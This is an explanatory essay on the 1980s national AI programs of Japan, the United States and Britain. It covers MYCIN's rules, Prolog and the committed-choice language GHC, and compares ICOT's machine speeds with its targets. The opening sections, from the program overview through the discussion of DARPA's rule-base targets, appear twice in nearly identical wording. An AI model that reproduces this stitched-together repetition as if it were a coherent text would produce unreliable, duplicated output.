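# What the government AI programs of the 1980s teach about forecasting AI methods

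## What the 1980s programs were betting on

In the early 1980s three governments began large research programs in computing and artificial intelligence (AI). Japan opened its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build a new kind of computer based on logic. The United States followed in 1983 with Strategic Computing, in which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) aimed to build military machines that could see, understand speech and plan. Britain started the Alvey Programme the same year, paying companies and universities to work together on advanced computing. All three programs relied, in different proportions, on expert systems and logic programming, two techniques that university laboratories had developed over the previous decade or so.

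### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that draws conclusions by applying if-then rules that its builders have collected from human specialists. Its knowledge base holds the rules, along with facts about the subject. Its inference engine is a general procedure for choosing and applying rules, and contains no information about the subject. A rule fires when the engine finds that its "if" part holds and adds its "then" part to the system's conclusions. The usual measure of an expert system's speed in the 1980s was rule firings per second.

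The best-known early example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University began in 1972 to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print several of its rules. Three of them, in simplified form, help to identify a bacterium from a patient's blood:

- Rule 9: if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and round, then it is probably *Neisseria*.
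- Rule 37: if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch it in hospital, then it probably belongs to the category Enterobacteriaceae.
- Rule 3: if the sample came from a sterile source, and the organism matches a member of its category in how it grows in air, then it is probably that member.

Suppose the organism is a gram-negative rod from a sterile source, it grows with or without oxygen, and the patient fell ill at home. A forward-chaining engine starts from these data. Rule 9 does not apply, because the organism is not round. Rule 37 fires and supplies the category that Rule 3 requires, so Rule 3 fires next and names a species, which completes the inference.

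Backward chaining instead starts from the goal, the identity of the organism, and looks for rules whose "then" part would settle it. Rule 9 fails on shape. Rule 3 needs the category, so the category becomes a new goal, and Rule 37 can settle that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. No rule can establish where the patient caught it, so the program prompts the doctor for that fact. The answer is the same as with forward chaining, but the doctor supplies only the facts that some line of reasoning needs. MYCIN worked mainly backward, but Bruce Buchanan, one of its builders, explained in *Research on Expert Systems* (1981) that forward chaining made it easier for a specialist to predict what a new rule would do.

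Backward chaining also let MYCIN explain its reasoning. A doctor who wondered why the hospital question mattered could type WHY, and the program printed Rule 37 in English, separating the clauses it had already settled from the one still open. Typing WHY again brought up Rule 3, one level higher. If the doctor typed HOW about an established fact, the program gave the rule behind it or, for the staining result, replied "You said so" with the number of the question. MYCIN did this simply, by keeping a record of every goal and rule it had tried and printing the rule that had produced the step in question. It could print the rules in English because its builders had composed them from 60 standard pieces, each with an English template.

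Officials liked that users could inspect how an expert system reached its conclusions. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the founding plan of the American program, contrasted expert systems with "black boxes" that users could not inspect. But showing a doctor which rule the system used does not tell the doctor why to believe it. Buchanan reported that when the Stanford group turned MYCIN's rules into a teaching program, students could not understand or remember the rules without some of the causal reasoning behind them. According to *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, this happened because the rules are shortcuts that compress a model of the disease, and they can be justified only by that model, which they leave out.

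### Logic programming

Logic programming means writing a program as logical statements and letting the machine compute by drawing inferences from them. Its best-known language is Prolog, which Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel developed in Marseille in the summer of 1972. The four lines below adapt an example that one of the field's founders, Kowalski (1982), gave in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*:

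```
part_of(tyre, wheel).
part_of(wheel, bicycle).
contained_in(X, Y) :- part_of(X, Y).
contained_in(X, Z) :- part_of(X, Y), contained_in(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are facts. The other two are rules, in which ":-" reads as "if", the comma reads as "and", and a capital letter stands for any object. Together the rules state that a thing contains its immediate parts and also whatever those parts contain. Now take the query `contained_in(tyre, bicycle)`, which asks whether a bicycle contains a tyre:

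1. Line 3 would settle the matter if a tyre were an immediate part of a bicycle. Prolog looks for that fact, does not find it, and moves on to line 4.
2. Line 4 replaces the query with two smaller ones: find some Y that a tyre is part of, then show that the bicycle contains Y.
3. Line 1 answers the first of these. Y is the wheel.
4. The second is now `contained_in(wheel, bicycle)`. Line 3 reduces it to `part_of(wheel, bicycle)`, which is line 2, and Prolog answers yes.

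This is backward chaining again, and each step that replaces a query with simpler ones is a logical inference. If the query has a variable in place of the tyre, the same four lines will also list everything a bicycle contains, without anyone having to write a separate search procedure.

Logic programming was attractive because the programmer states what is true and the machine works out what to do. Kowalski (1988), in *The Early Years of Logic Programming*, recalls the formula "Algorithm = Logic + Control". Prolog's control is fixed, so the programmer has to adjust the logic until it runs well. Kowalski gives the example of a program that lists the parts of a bicycle. The obvious way to write it is with one relation and one rule: X is part of Z if X is part of Y and Y is part of Z. The rule is true, but when Kowalski posed the query "what is part of a bicycle?", the system printed the wheel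 and the brake set and then looped forever without reaching the tyre. A second relation, `contained_in`, prevents the loop.

Logic programming also appealed to people planning new hardware because, when two rules lead to the same conclusion, two processors can test them at the same time. Kowalski called logic the "missing link" between the rule languages of expert systems and the parallel computers that engineers wanted to build, and Japan's planners took a similar view.

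### What people still had to supply

Neither technique produced knowledge. People had to write down facts, such as that a tyre is part of a wheel, and work with specialists in infectious disease to turn years of practice into rules. The Stanford group called this work knowledge engineering, and it was slow. Buchanan cited an estimate by the British researcher Donald Michie that a knowledge base grew by about two debugged rules a week. MYCIN's 450 rules had taken about two years. INTERNIST, a program for internal medicine, covered about 30 percent of its field after more than ten years of work by a senior physician and several colleagues. Usually one expert had to approve every change, because contradictions between experts were too subtle for a program or an engineer to catch. Later writers call this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. William Clancey, who had labeled his printout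 of the rules "What Mycin Knows", came to think the label was wrong and wrote that a better one would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

People also had to notice what they had left out, because Prolog treats anything it cannot derive as false. Kowalski called this assumption "extremely dangerous" and illustrated it with his own toy database, which returned "no" when he asked whether a pedal is part of a cycle, because nobody had entered any data about pedals.

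A statistical method gets its behavior from data instead. The weight of 0.8 in MYCIN's Rule 9 is a doctor's judgment of how strongly the evidence suggests that a round gram-negative organism is *Neisseria*. A statistical program would set the weight by counting how often such organisms turned out to be *Neisseria* in the records of past patients. Most medical diagnosis programs of the time combined their evidence with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. MYCIN's builders also started from that model but, as they recount in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, gradually stopped treating their weights purely as probabilities. Buchanan granted that statistical programs performed well on many important problems, but complained that a user learned little from seeing the algebra again. Rules like MYCIN's were easier for a person to understand, but someone had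 to write them by hand.

The leading statistical method today is the neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts using examples. A neuro-symbolic, or hybrid, system combines a trained network with explicit symbols, rules, programs or proofs to try to keep the advantages of both.

### The field around 1981

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum started DENDRAL, the expert system that preceded MYCIN, at Stanford in the mid-1960s. It worked out the structure of an unknown organic compound from the fragments recorded by a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules apart with electrons. Sources differ on which program counts as the original expert system. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, call their program the first expert system for scientific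 hypothesis formation, while Newell, in his *Foreword* to the Stanford group's book, calls MYCIN the "granddaddy" of expert systems.

DENDRAL mattered to the governments more for its lesson about building AI programs than for its chemistry. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, it was the first AI program to stress specialized knowledge over general problem-solving methods. If specialized knowledge was what made a program good, adding more should make it better. MYCIN strengthened the case because its medical rules were separate from the engine that applied them. The Stanford group removed the rules, named the remainder EMYCIN, and added new rules to build advisers on subjects from nutrition to circuit faults. Wyatt, of University College London, credits EMYCIN's release with prompting wide experimentation in universities and companies in the early 1980s.

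*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, which first appeared in 1979, also reported a good test result. A physician with no knowledge of MYCIN's meningitis rules chose ten difficult cases. For each case, the test compared prescriptions from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, three less senior doctors and trainees, and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing that a program had written some of them. They accepted 65 percent of MYCIN's, against an average of 55.5 percent for the five Stanford specialists and 30 percent for a medical student. Ten cases are few, and Buchanan did not regard MYCIN's lead over the specialists as significant. People had also condensed each case into a written summary before running the program. Still, MYCIN's 450 rules had done about as well as the specialists on a narrow task.

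DARPA's planners wrote that expert systems had already matched capable humans at "situation analysis", so they set out to make the systems larger and faster, with knowledge bases of 30,000 rules and machines that could fire 12,000 rules a second. Other areas of AI also seemed to need faster computers. One experimental cart needed 15 minutes of computing for every meter it moved down a corridor, and the planners estimated that a military vehicle's vision system would need a machine roughly ten thousand or more times faster than the best affordable ones of the day. Ordinary processors were improving by only 20 to 30 percent a year, so the planners turned to parallel hardware.

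## What the 1980s programs were betting on

In the early 1980s three governments began large research programs in computing and artificial intelligence (AI). Japan opened its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build a new kind of computer around logic. The United States followed in 1983 with Strategic Computing, in which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) aimed to build military machines that could see, understand speech and plan. In the same year Britain started the Alvey Programme, which paid companies and universities to work together on advanced computing. All three relied, in different proportions, on expert systems and logic programming, two techniques from university laboratories.

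### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that draws conclusions by applying if-then rules collected from human specialists. Its two main parts are a knowledge base, which holds the rules and facts about the subject, and an inference engine, which chooses and applies the rules and contains nothing specific to the subject. A rule fires when the engine finds that its "if" part holds and adds its "then" part to the conclusions. Rule firings per second were the usual measure of an expert system's speed in the 1980s.

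The best-known early example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University began in 1972 to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print several of its rules. Three of them, in simplified form, help to identify a bacterium from a patient's blood:

- Rule 9: if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and round, then it is probably *Neisseria*.
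- Rule 37: if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch it in hospital, then it probably belongs to the category Enterobacteriaceae.
- Rule 3: if the sample came from a sterile source, and the organism matches a member of its category in how it grows in air, then it is probably that member.

Suppose the organism is a gram-negative rod from a sterile source, it grows with or without oxygen, and the patient fell ill at home. A forward-chaining engine starts from these data. Rule 9 does not apply, because the organism is not round. Rule 37 fires and supplies the category. Rule 3 requires that category, so it fires next and identifies a species, completing the inference in two rule firings.

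Backward chaining runs the other way. The engine starts from the goal, identifying the organism, and looks for rules whose "then" part would settle it. Rule 9 fails on the organism's shape. Rule 3 needs the category, so the category becomes a new goal, and Rule 37 can settle that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. No rule concludes anything about where the patient caught it, so the program asks the doctor. The engine reaches the same answer, but the doctor has to supply only the facts that some line of reasoning needs. MYCIN worked mainly backward, but Bruce Buchanan, one of its builders, explained in *Research on Expert Systems* (1981) that forward chaining made it easier for a specialist to predict what a new rule would do.

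Backward chaining also let MYCIN explain its reasoning. A doctor could type WHY to see why the hospital question mattered, and the program printed Rule 37 in English, listing the clauses it had already settled separately from the one still open. Typing WHY again brought up Rule 3, one level higher. Typing HOW about an established fact brought up the rule behind it or, for the staining result, the reply "You said so" with the number of the question. The mechanism was simple. MYCIN kept a record of every goal and rule it had tried, and its builders had composed the rules from 60 standard pieces, each with an English template.

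This appealed to officials. DARPA's founding plan for the American program, *Strategic Computing* (1983), contrasted expert systems with "black boxes" whose workings users could not inspect. But printing a rule shows a doctor only which rule fired, not why anyone should believe it. Buchanan reported that when the Stanford group built a tutor on MYCIN's rules, students could not understand or remember the rules without some of the causal reasoning behind them. According to *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, the rules are shortcuts that compress a model of the disease, and only that model, which the rules leave out, can justify them.

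### Logic programming

Logic programming means writing a program as logical statements and letting the machine compute by drawing inferences from them. Its best-known language is Prolog, which Alain Colmerauer and Philippe Roussel developed in Marseille in the summer of 1972. The four lines below adapt an example that one of the field's founders, Kowalski (1982), gave in *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*:

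```
part_of(tyre, wheel).
part_of(wheel, bicycle).
contained_in(X, Y) :- part_of(X, Y).
contained_in(X, Z) :- part_of(X, Y), contained_in(Y, Z).
```

The first two lines are facts. The other two are rules, in which ":-" reads as "if", the comma between conditions reads as "and", and a capital letter stands for any object. Now take the query `contained_in(tyre, bicycle)`, which asks whether a bicycle contains a tyre:

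1. Line 3 would settle the matter if a tyre were an immediate part of a bicycle. Prolog looks for that fact, does not find it, and moves on to line 4.
2. Line 4 replaces the query with two smaller ones: find some Y that a tyre is part of, then show that the bicycle contains Y.
3. Line 1 answers the first of these. Y is the wheel.
4. The second is now `contained_in(wheel, bicycle)`. Line 3 reduces it to `part_of(wheel, bicycle)`, which is line 2, and Prolog answers yes.

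This is backward chaining again, and each step that replaces a query with simpler ones is a logical inference. If the query has a variable in place of the tyre, the same four lines will also list everything a bicycle contains, so nobody has to write a separate search procedure.

The attraction of logic programming was that the programmer states what is true and the machine works out what to do. Kowalski (1988), in *The Early Years of Logic Programming*, sums up this division as "Algorithm = Logic + Control". Prolog fixes the control, so the programmer has to adjust the logic until the program runs well. For example, the obvious program for listing a bicycle's parts uses one relation and one rule: X is part of Z if X is part of Y and Y is part of Z. The rule is true, but Kowalski reported that when the query was "what is part of a bicycle?", the system printed the wheel and the brake set and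 then looped forever without reaching the tyre. Adding a second relation, `contained_in`, prevents the loop.

Logic programming also appealed to people planning new hardware, because if two rules lead to the same conclusion, two processors can test them at the same time. Kowalski called logic the "missing link" between the rule languages of expert systems and the languages that designers of parallel computers were using. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who chaired the theory group of Japan's project, made a similar argument.

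### What people still had to supply

Neither technique produced knowledge, so people had to supply it. They had to write down that a tyre is part of a wheel, and work with a specialist in infectious disease to turn years of practice into rules. The Stanford group called this slow work knowledge engineering. Buchanan cited an estimate by the British researcher Donald Michie that a knowledge base grew by about two rules a week, including the time spent finding and correcting errors. MYCIN's 450 rules took about two years. INTERNIST, a program for internal medicine, covered some 30 percent of its field after more than ten years of work by a senior physician and several colleagues. A single expert usually had to approve every change, because contradictions between experts were too subtle for a program or an engineer to catch. Later writers call this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.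 William Clancey, who had labeled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", later wrote that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate.

People also had to notice what they had left out. Kowalski's system treated anything it could not derive as false, an assumption he called "extremely dangerous". His toy database answered "no" when asked whether a pedal is part of a cycle, because nobody had entered the pedals.

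A statistical method gets its behavior from data instead. MYCIN's Rule 9 carries a weight of 0.8, a human judgment of how strongly the evidence points to *Neisseria*. A statistical program would count how often round gram-negative organisms in past patients' records turned out to be *Neisseria*, and use the count. Most medical diagnosis programs of the time combined their evidence with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. MYCIN's builders also started from that model but gradually stopped interpreting their weights purely as probabilities, as they recount in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. Buchanan granted that statistical programs performed well on many important problems, but complained that a user learned little from seeing the algebra again.

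The leading statistical method today is the neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts using examples. A neuro-symbolic, or hybrid, system combines a trained network with explicit symbols, rules, programs or proofs. Its designers hope it will learn from data and still contain something a person or a machine can check.

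### The field around 1981

MYCIN grew out of DENDRAL, which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum started at Stanford in the mid-1960s. DENDRAL helped chemists work out the structure of an unknown organic compound from the readings of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules apart with electrons. Accounts differ on which program was the original expert system. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, claim that theirs was the first expert system for scientific hypothesis formation, while Newell's *Foreword* to the Stanford group's book calls MYCIN the "granddaddy" of expert systems.

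DENDRAL's lesson about knowledge mattered more to the governments than its chemistry. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, it was the first AI program to emphasize specialized knowledge over general problem-solving methods. If knowledge made the difference, adding more of it should make a program better. MYCIN strengthened the case because its medical rules were separate from the engine that applied them. The Stanford group removed the rules, called what was left EMYCIN, and added new rules to build advisers on subjects from nutrition to circuit faults. Wyatt, of University College London, credits EMYCIN's release with prompting widespread experimentation in universities and companies in the early 1980s.

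MYCIN also did well in a test that Yu, Fagan and colleagues describe in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, a study that first appeared in 1979. A physician who did not know MYCIN's meningitis rules chose ten difficult cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment that the patients had received. Eight outside specialists then rated every prescription without knowing that one of the prescribers was a program. They accepted 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions, against an average of 55.5 percent for the five Stanford specialists and 30 percent for the student. There were only ten cases, and Buchanan did not regard MYCIN's lead over the specialists as significant. People had also summarized each case before anyone ran the program. Still, on a narrow task, a program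 with a few hundred rules did about as well as the specialists.

DARPA's planners wrote that expert systems had already matched capable humans at "situation analysis", and they proposed making the systems larger and faster, with knowledge bases of 30,000 rules on machines that could fire 12,000 rules a second. Computing speed seemed to limit other areas of AI just as much. One experimental cart needed 15 minutes of computing for every meter it moved down a corridor. The planners estimated that a military vehicle would need a trillion operations a second for its vision, when affordable machines managed fewer than 100 million. Rivalry with Japan added urgency. Nilsson (2009), in *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program*, recalls the worry that Japan's project would threaten American leadership in computing.

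People closer to the work were more cautious. *Seeds of AI*, a 1980 booklet on such programs, described most of them as "still immature". Buchanan expected expert systems to remain "severely constrained" until researchers better understood how to represent causes, time, space and plans, and he noted that the programs gave little guidance about where their expertise ended. Adding more rules of the same kind would not remove these limits, and writing them would take a long time. At Michie's rate of two rules a week, one team would need about 290 years to write 30,000 rules, and many teams working in parallel would run into the contradictions that made a single expert necessary.

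DARPA's planners knew that getting knowledge out of experts was the slowest step, and they proposed software that would take it in directly from experts, text and data. By Buchanan's account, in 1981 such software helped only when the program already contained an initial framework to build on. The bet on very large rule bases therefore depended on a tool that nobody yet had. By 1986, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik were warning in *Expert Systems* of a wave of "unrealistic expectations" about the whole field.

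### Two kinds of forecast

The plans of the 1980s mix two kinds of claim. A capability forecast is a claim that machines will be able to do a stated task by a stated date, whatever the method. For example, one of DARPA's objectives for fiscal year 1992 was for a computer to recognize sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary, spoken by anyone in natural grammar, with moderate noise and low stress. A machine could meet this objective using rules, statistics or a method nobody had thought of in 1983.

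A method forecast, or paradigm bet, is a claim that a particular approach will deliver the capability. The same planners expected that a system to help commanders manage a carrier battle group would consist of linked expert systems with about 20,000 rules. A system with no rules at all could turn out to give good advice, so to score a method forecast, one has to check how the system that does the job works. The number of rules and the speed at which they fire measure progress along the chosen route, but a team could write all 20,000 rules and find that the system gives bad advice. DARPA's planners offered their rules-per-second figures "for comparison purposes only".

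The main method bets of the three programs were these:

| Program | Country | Years | Main bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation project | Japan | 1982–1992 | Logic programming on highly parallel computers |
| Strategic Computing | United States | 1983–1993 | Large expert systems, with vision, speech and language, on parallel computers |
| Alvey Programme | Britain | 1983–1988 | Expert systems, alongside better chips, software engineering and user interfaces |

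## Japan's Fifth Generation project and logic programming

Japan tied its program to one technique more tightly than the United States or Britain did. Earlier computer projects at its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had aimed to catch up with foreign manufacturers, and by the late 1970s officials wanted a project that nobody could dismiss as copying. A research committee began work in 1979 and held well over a hundred meetings. It considered scientific supercomputers, large databases and better workstations, and proposed a parallel machine that would draw inferences from stored knowledge. Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's leading researchers, described the deliberations in an overview. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduced it for Western readers.

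According to *Introduction to the fifth generation*, MITI announced the plan at a conference in October 1981, alongside national projects in supercomputing and robotics. In 1982 the ministry and the computer manufacturers set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to carry it out, with Kazuhiro Fuchi as research director.

### Three layers of promises

The planners made promises at three levels, and much of the later disagreement about the project arose because people judged promises at one level by the standards of another.

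The public vision concerned what computers would do for ordinary users. In a passage quoted in Gaines's *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, Tohru Moto-oka of Tokyo University, who chaired the main committee, wrote that the new systems would be as intelligent as people. People would talk to the machines, which would translate between languages and give expert advice. The hopes included 90 percent accuracy in translating between Japanese and English, with a 100,000-word dictionary, and 95 percent accuracy in recognizing continuous speech. Gaines traced the emphasis on easy conversation to the chip industry, which was heading for a surplus that only household buyers could absorb, and households would buy computers only if anyone could use them.

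The official technical goal was much narrower. ICOT would build a prototype with a thousand processors, running at 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). A machine could reach that speed without being able to translate text correctly. A logic programming language would connect the hardware to the software. According to Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, the best Prolog systems of 1981 ran at 40,000 LIPS, so the planners wanted a 2,500-fold to 25,000-fold increase.

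The project also set milestones for each stage under its technical goal. Gaines lists a sequential machine, which performs one inference at a time, running at 30,000 LIPS in December 1983. The trade paper Tech Monitor gave the middle-stage target as 64 processors reaching a combined 2 million LIPS by March 1989.

The translation target is a capability forecast. The technical goal contains a method forecast, namely that logic programming would connect knowledge-based applications to parallel hardware. ICOT's researchers knew that this was a bet. Ueda, who designed the project's main language, calls it a "working hypothesis" in his lecture *言語をつくる* ("Making Languages") (2018), and describes the gap between the applications and the hardware as a vast space where almost any design was possible.

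The press added to the confusion by conflating the Fifth Generation with MITI's separate supercomputer project, which aimed at 10 billion arithmetic operations a second for scientific work. Gaines complained that the essential difference between the two had been lost.

By August 1984, ICOT had largely set aside its best-known promises, eight years before critics judged the project against them. *Japan's Fifth Generation Project* (Laws, 1984) summarizes a *New York Times* report from that month, based on an interview with Fuchi. ICOT had drastically cut its spending on computer vision, speech understanding and translation, but kept working on reasoning, understanding written language and automatic programming. Project officials said it was natural for vague goals to narrow, and that several companies were working on the dropped problems themselves.

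### Money and staff

The same report put the cut in second-stage funding at 50 percent. That must mean a cut from the planned budget, because actual spending rose. By Furukawa's figures, MITI spent about 8 billion yen on the three-year initial stage and 22 billion on the four-year intermediate stage. The final stage cost about 25 billion, and the ministry extended it from three years to four so that ICOT could evaluate and improve the prototype. The project cost about 54 billion yen over eleven years, which Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts to $416.54 million. The planners had first talked of spending much more. Fuchi told the *Times* that he had found it "rather difficult to spend 100 billion yen" and that qualified researchers were harder to find than money.

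ICOT opened with about 40 researchers on loan from industry. Ueda gives a range of 40 to 100 over the life of the project, while Michard (1992), reporting on its last major conference, counted about 200 people including foreign visitors. Most of the researchers on loan came for three years and then went back to their companies. As Warren understood it, ICOT could not choose most of its staff, and he thought this was a handicap that comparable institutes in Europe and America did not share. The loans spread new skills through the industry, but the companies were reluctant to lend more people. A Fujitsu official told the *Times* in 1984 that the project would produce technology for the 1990s, while the company needed products sooner.

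### From Prolog to committed choice

ICOT began with Prolog and used it for nearly everything. Its researchers wrote an operating system for their own workstation in ESP, an extended Prolog. They also developed a related language, CIL, and used it to build DUALS, a program for understanding natural language. They then ran into trouble because Prolog had no notion of concurrency, meaning several activities that run at once and exchange results. Furukawa called this "one serious problem inherent to Prolog."

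The trouble comes from the way Prolog searches. It tries one rule, and if that fails, it undoes the attempt and tries the next. This is simple on a single processor. But if one processor sends a provisional value to a second, which uses it and sends a result to a third, all three have to undo their work when the first attempt fails. Undoing work is an even bigger problem in an operating system, because a program cannot take back a line it has already printed.

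In April 1983 a group led by Furukawa started designing a general-purpose parallel language for writing parallel algorithms, an operating system and programs that manipulate other programs. In October the group invited Keith Clark and Steve Gregory, the designers of a concurrent logic language called PARLOG, and Ehud Shapiro, the designer of another called Concurrent Prolog. Ueda recalls that Shapiro's verdict on the draft requirements was "Too many good features." The group then looked instead for the smallest set of additions that would turn logic programming into an expressive concurrent language. It took Concurrent Prolog as its starting point in February 1984. That December Ueda proposed a simpler design, Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC), and built a working prototype in a day and a half. The hardware engineers liked it, and early in 1985 ICOT adopted it as the basis of KL1, the project's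 kernel language.

GHC, PARLOG and Concurrent Prolog are committed-choice languages. Each rule has a guard, a test that decides whether the rule may apply. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), the system executes only the first rule whose guard succeeds and never returns to the others.

The effect shows up in the program about bicycle parts. To answer `contained_in(tyre, bicycle)`, Prolog first tries the rule for immediate parts, fails, and then succeeds with the rule that goes through the wheel. Here is a direct translation into GHC:

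```
part_of(tyre, Y)   :- true | Y = wheel.
part_of(wheel, Y)  :- true | Y = bicycle.
contained_in(X, Z) :- true | part_of(X, Z).
contained_in(X, Z) :- true | part_of(X, Y), contained_in(Y, Z).
```

The guard stands between ":-" and the vertical bar, and `true` is a guard that always passes. The two facts have changed shape because a GHC system may not fill in an unknown from the query while it is still choosing a rule. It can do so only after the bar, so `Y = wheel` has to go there. The same query now runs as follows:

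1. The guards of lines 3 and 4 both pass, so the system may take either rule. Suppose it takes line 3. It discards line 4.
2. Line 3 turns the query into `part_of(tyre, bicycle)`.
3. Line 1 matches the tyre and then tries to make "bicycle" equal to "wheel", which fails.
4. Prolog would go back and try line 4. The GHC system cannot, and the whole query fails, although a bicycle does contain a tyre.

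To get the right answer, the programmer has to write guards that never let the system take a wrong turn. One way is to replace lines 3 and 4 with these:

```
contained_in(X, Z, A) :- true   | part_of(X, Y), compare(Y, Z, A).
compare(Y, Z, A)      :- Y = Z  | A = yes.
compare(Y, Z, A)      :- Y \= Z | contained_in(Y, Z, A).
```

Now `part_of` and `compare` are separate processes that can run on two processors. They communicate through the shared variable Y. `compare` waits until `part_of` has given Y a value. It then answers yes if Y is the object in the query, and otherwise moves up one level. For the tyre, Y becomes the wheel, then the bicycle, and the answer is yes. A complete program would need another rule to answer no. Since the system never undoes a choice, a processor can act on a value as soon as it arrives.

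The repaired program works only because each part belongs to exactly one larger part. If a bolt belonged to both the wheel and the brake set, `part_of` would commit to one of them and might miss the answer, so the programmer would have to write code that collects both and follows each. The program can also no longer run backward. Prolog can use the original four lines to list everything a bicycle contains, but in GHC a query with an unknown part waits forever for its value.

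KL1 extended GHC with ways to assign processes to processors and to protect processes from one another. ICOT wrote a complete parallel operating system, PIMOS, in it. But ICOT's early work on natural language had relied on Prolog, and Haridi and Sundstrom report in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* that the researchers could not use that work effectively after the move to KL1. Efforts to compile Prolog's style of programming into KL1 "only partially succeeded". The move therefore weakened the link between the machines and natural language processing, one of the applications that had made the project famous.

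Researchers disagreed about how much of this ICOT could have avoided. Warren thought the institute was wrong to make programmers express parallelism themselves, since a system can find it automatically in a logic program. He considered KL1 too low-level for most users but too high-level to be an efficient foundation, and he doubted that it was still logic programming in the original sense. His group at Bristol had built Andorra-I, a system that combined Prolog's search with the core of GHC. Haridi and Sundstrom, whose institute in Sweden had worked on the same family of languages, agreed that the combination was possible but noted that the results came too late for ICOT to use. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, granted that KL1 was not a pure logical language but considered it the best compromise available when ICOT designed it. Users also found some standard problems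 awkward. *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) gives the example of a resource that many processes may read at once but only one may change.

### The machines against their targets

ICOT called its sequential machines PSI, for Personal Sequential Inference, and its parallel ones PIM, for Parallel Inference Machine. Ueda gives their dates and speeds. The first PSI, finished on 25 December 1983, ran at 35,000 LIPS, and ICOT made 100 copies. PSI-II followed in December 1986 and was about ten times as fast. Multi-PSI, completed in March 1988, linked 64 PSI-II processors in a grid and reached 5 million LIPS. According to *Multi-PSI*, a data sheet from the project, only the network controller was new hardware. The machine let the researchers develop KL1 and PIMOS before the final prototype existed.

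The final stage produced five models of PIM so that ICOT could compare designs. Sources give different speeds for them. *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, an American evaluation by Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), gives 150 million LIPS. Ueda gives 200 million for the 256-processor PIM/m, and *What is PIM?*, another project data sheet, gives about 250 million for the 512-processor PIM/p.

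| Stage | Fiscal years | Budget | Speed target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–84 | ¥8 billion | 30,000 LIPS by December 1983 | PSI, December 1983: 35,000 LIPS |
| Intermediate | 1985–88 | ¥22 billion | 2 million LIPS by March 1989 | Multi-PSI, March 1988: 5 million LIPS |
| Final | 1989–92 | about ¥25 billion | 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | PIM, 1992: 150 to 250 million LIPS |

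ICOT nominally met every speed target in the table, and it met the intermediate one a year early. It did less well on the schedule for its first parallel machine. Gaines had reported that one was scheduled for late 1984, but the earliest in Ueda's account is Multi-PSI.

The kind of inference being counted also changed. Tech Monitor had described the 2-million-LIPS machine as one for Prolog only, while the figure of 5 million for Multi-PSI is for KL1. Warren cautioned that KL1 inferences were "not quite as powerful" as Prolog ones because they lack built-in search. Even so, KL1 ran slowly at first. Five million LIPS over 64 processors is about 78,000 each, roughly a quarter of what a single PSI-II achieved on KL0, the project's sequential language.

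The PIM figures need similar care. The benchmark was `append`, a tiny program that joins two lists. The figure for PIM/p seems to be the speed of one processor multiplied by 512, which would leave out any time processors spend waiting for one another. ICOT also did not put a thousand processors into one machine. Its *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* gives a figure of "about 1,000 processors in total", and the largest model had 512. The upper end of the speed target, 1 billion LIPS, remained a forecast. Furukawa expected that a machine filling a large cabinet could reach it by about 2000.

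These qualifications do not change the picture much. Large parallel machines hardly existed in 1981, and ICOT went on to achieve more than a thousand times the performance of that year's best Prolog. Warren called the achievement remarkable, though he observed that advanced general-purpose processors already matched the PSI machines.

### The demonstration applications

By 1992 ICOT had programs for legal reasoning, genetic data analysis, chip design, automatic programming and natural language understanding, along with a theorem prover called MGTP. ICOT reported that the parallel versions ran several dozen to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor, and concluded that some systems performed well enough for practical use.

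A speedup of that kind compares a machine with one of its own processors. It shows that KL1 divides the work well, which was a real finding because these programs have irregular structures that were hard to split up by other means. It does not show whether a conventional program on an ordinary computer would have been just as fast. Warren argued that "Speedups and good load balancing are not enough by themselves." He wanted ICOT to compare its applications with the best conventional alternatives, for similar programming effort.

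Bibel defended the applications on different grounds, arguing that they proved logic made programmers more productive by orders of magnitude. ICOT's staff had written a great deal of parallel software in about two and a half years, including some 133,000 lines for PIMOS. That speed is impressive, but Bibel was comparing it with his general experience of conventional projects, since nobody had given the same task to a second team using another language.

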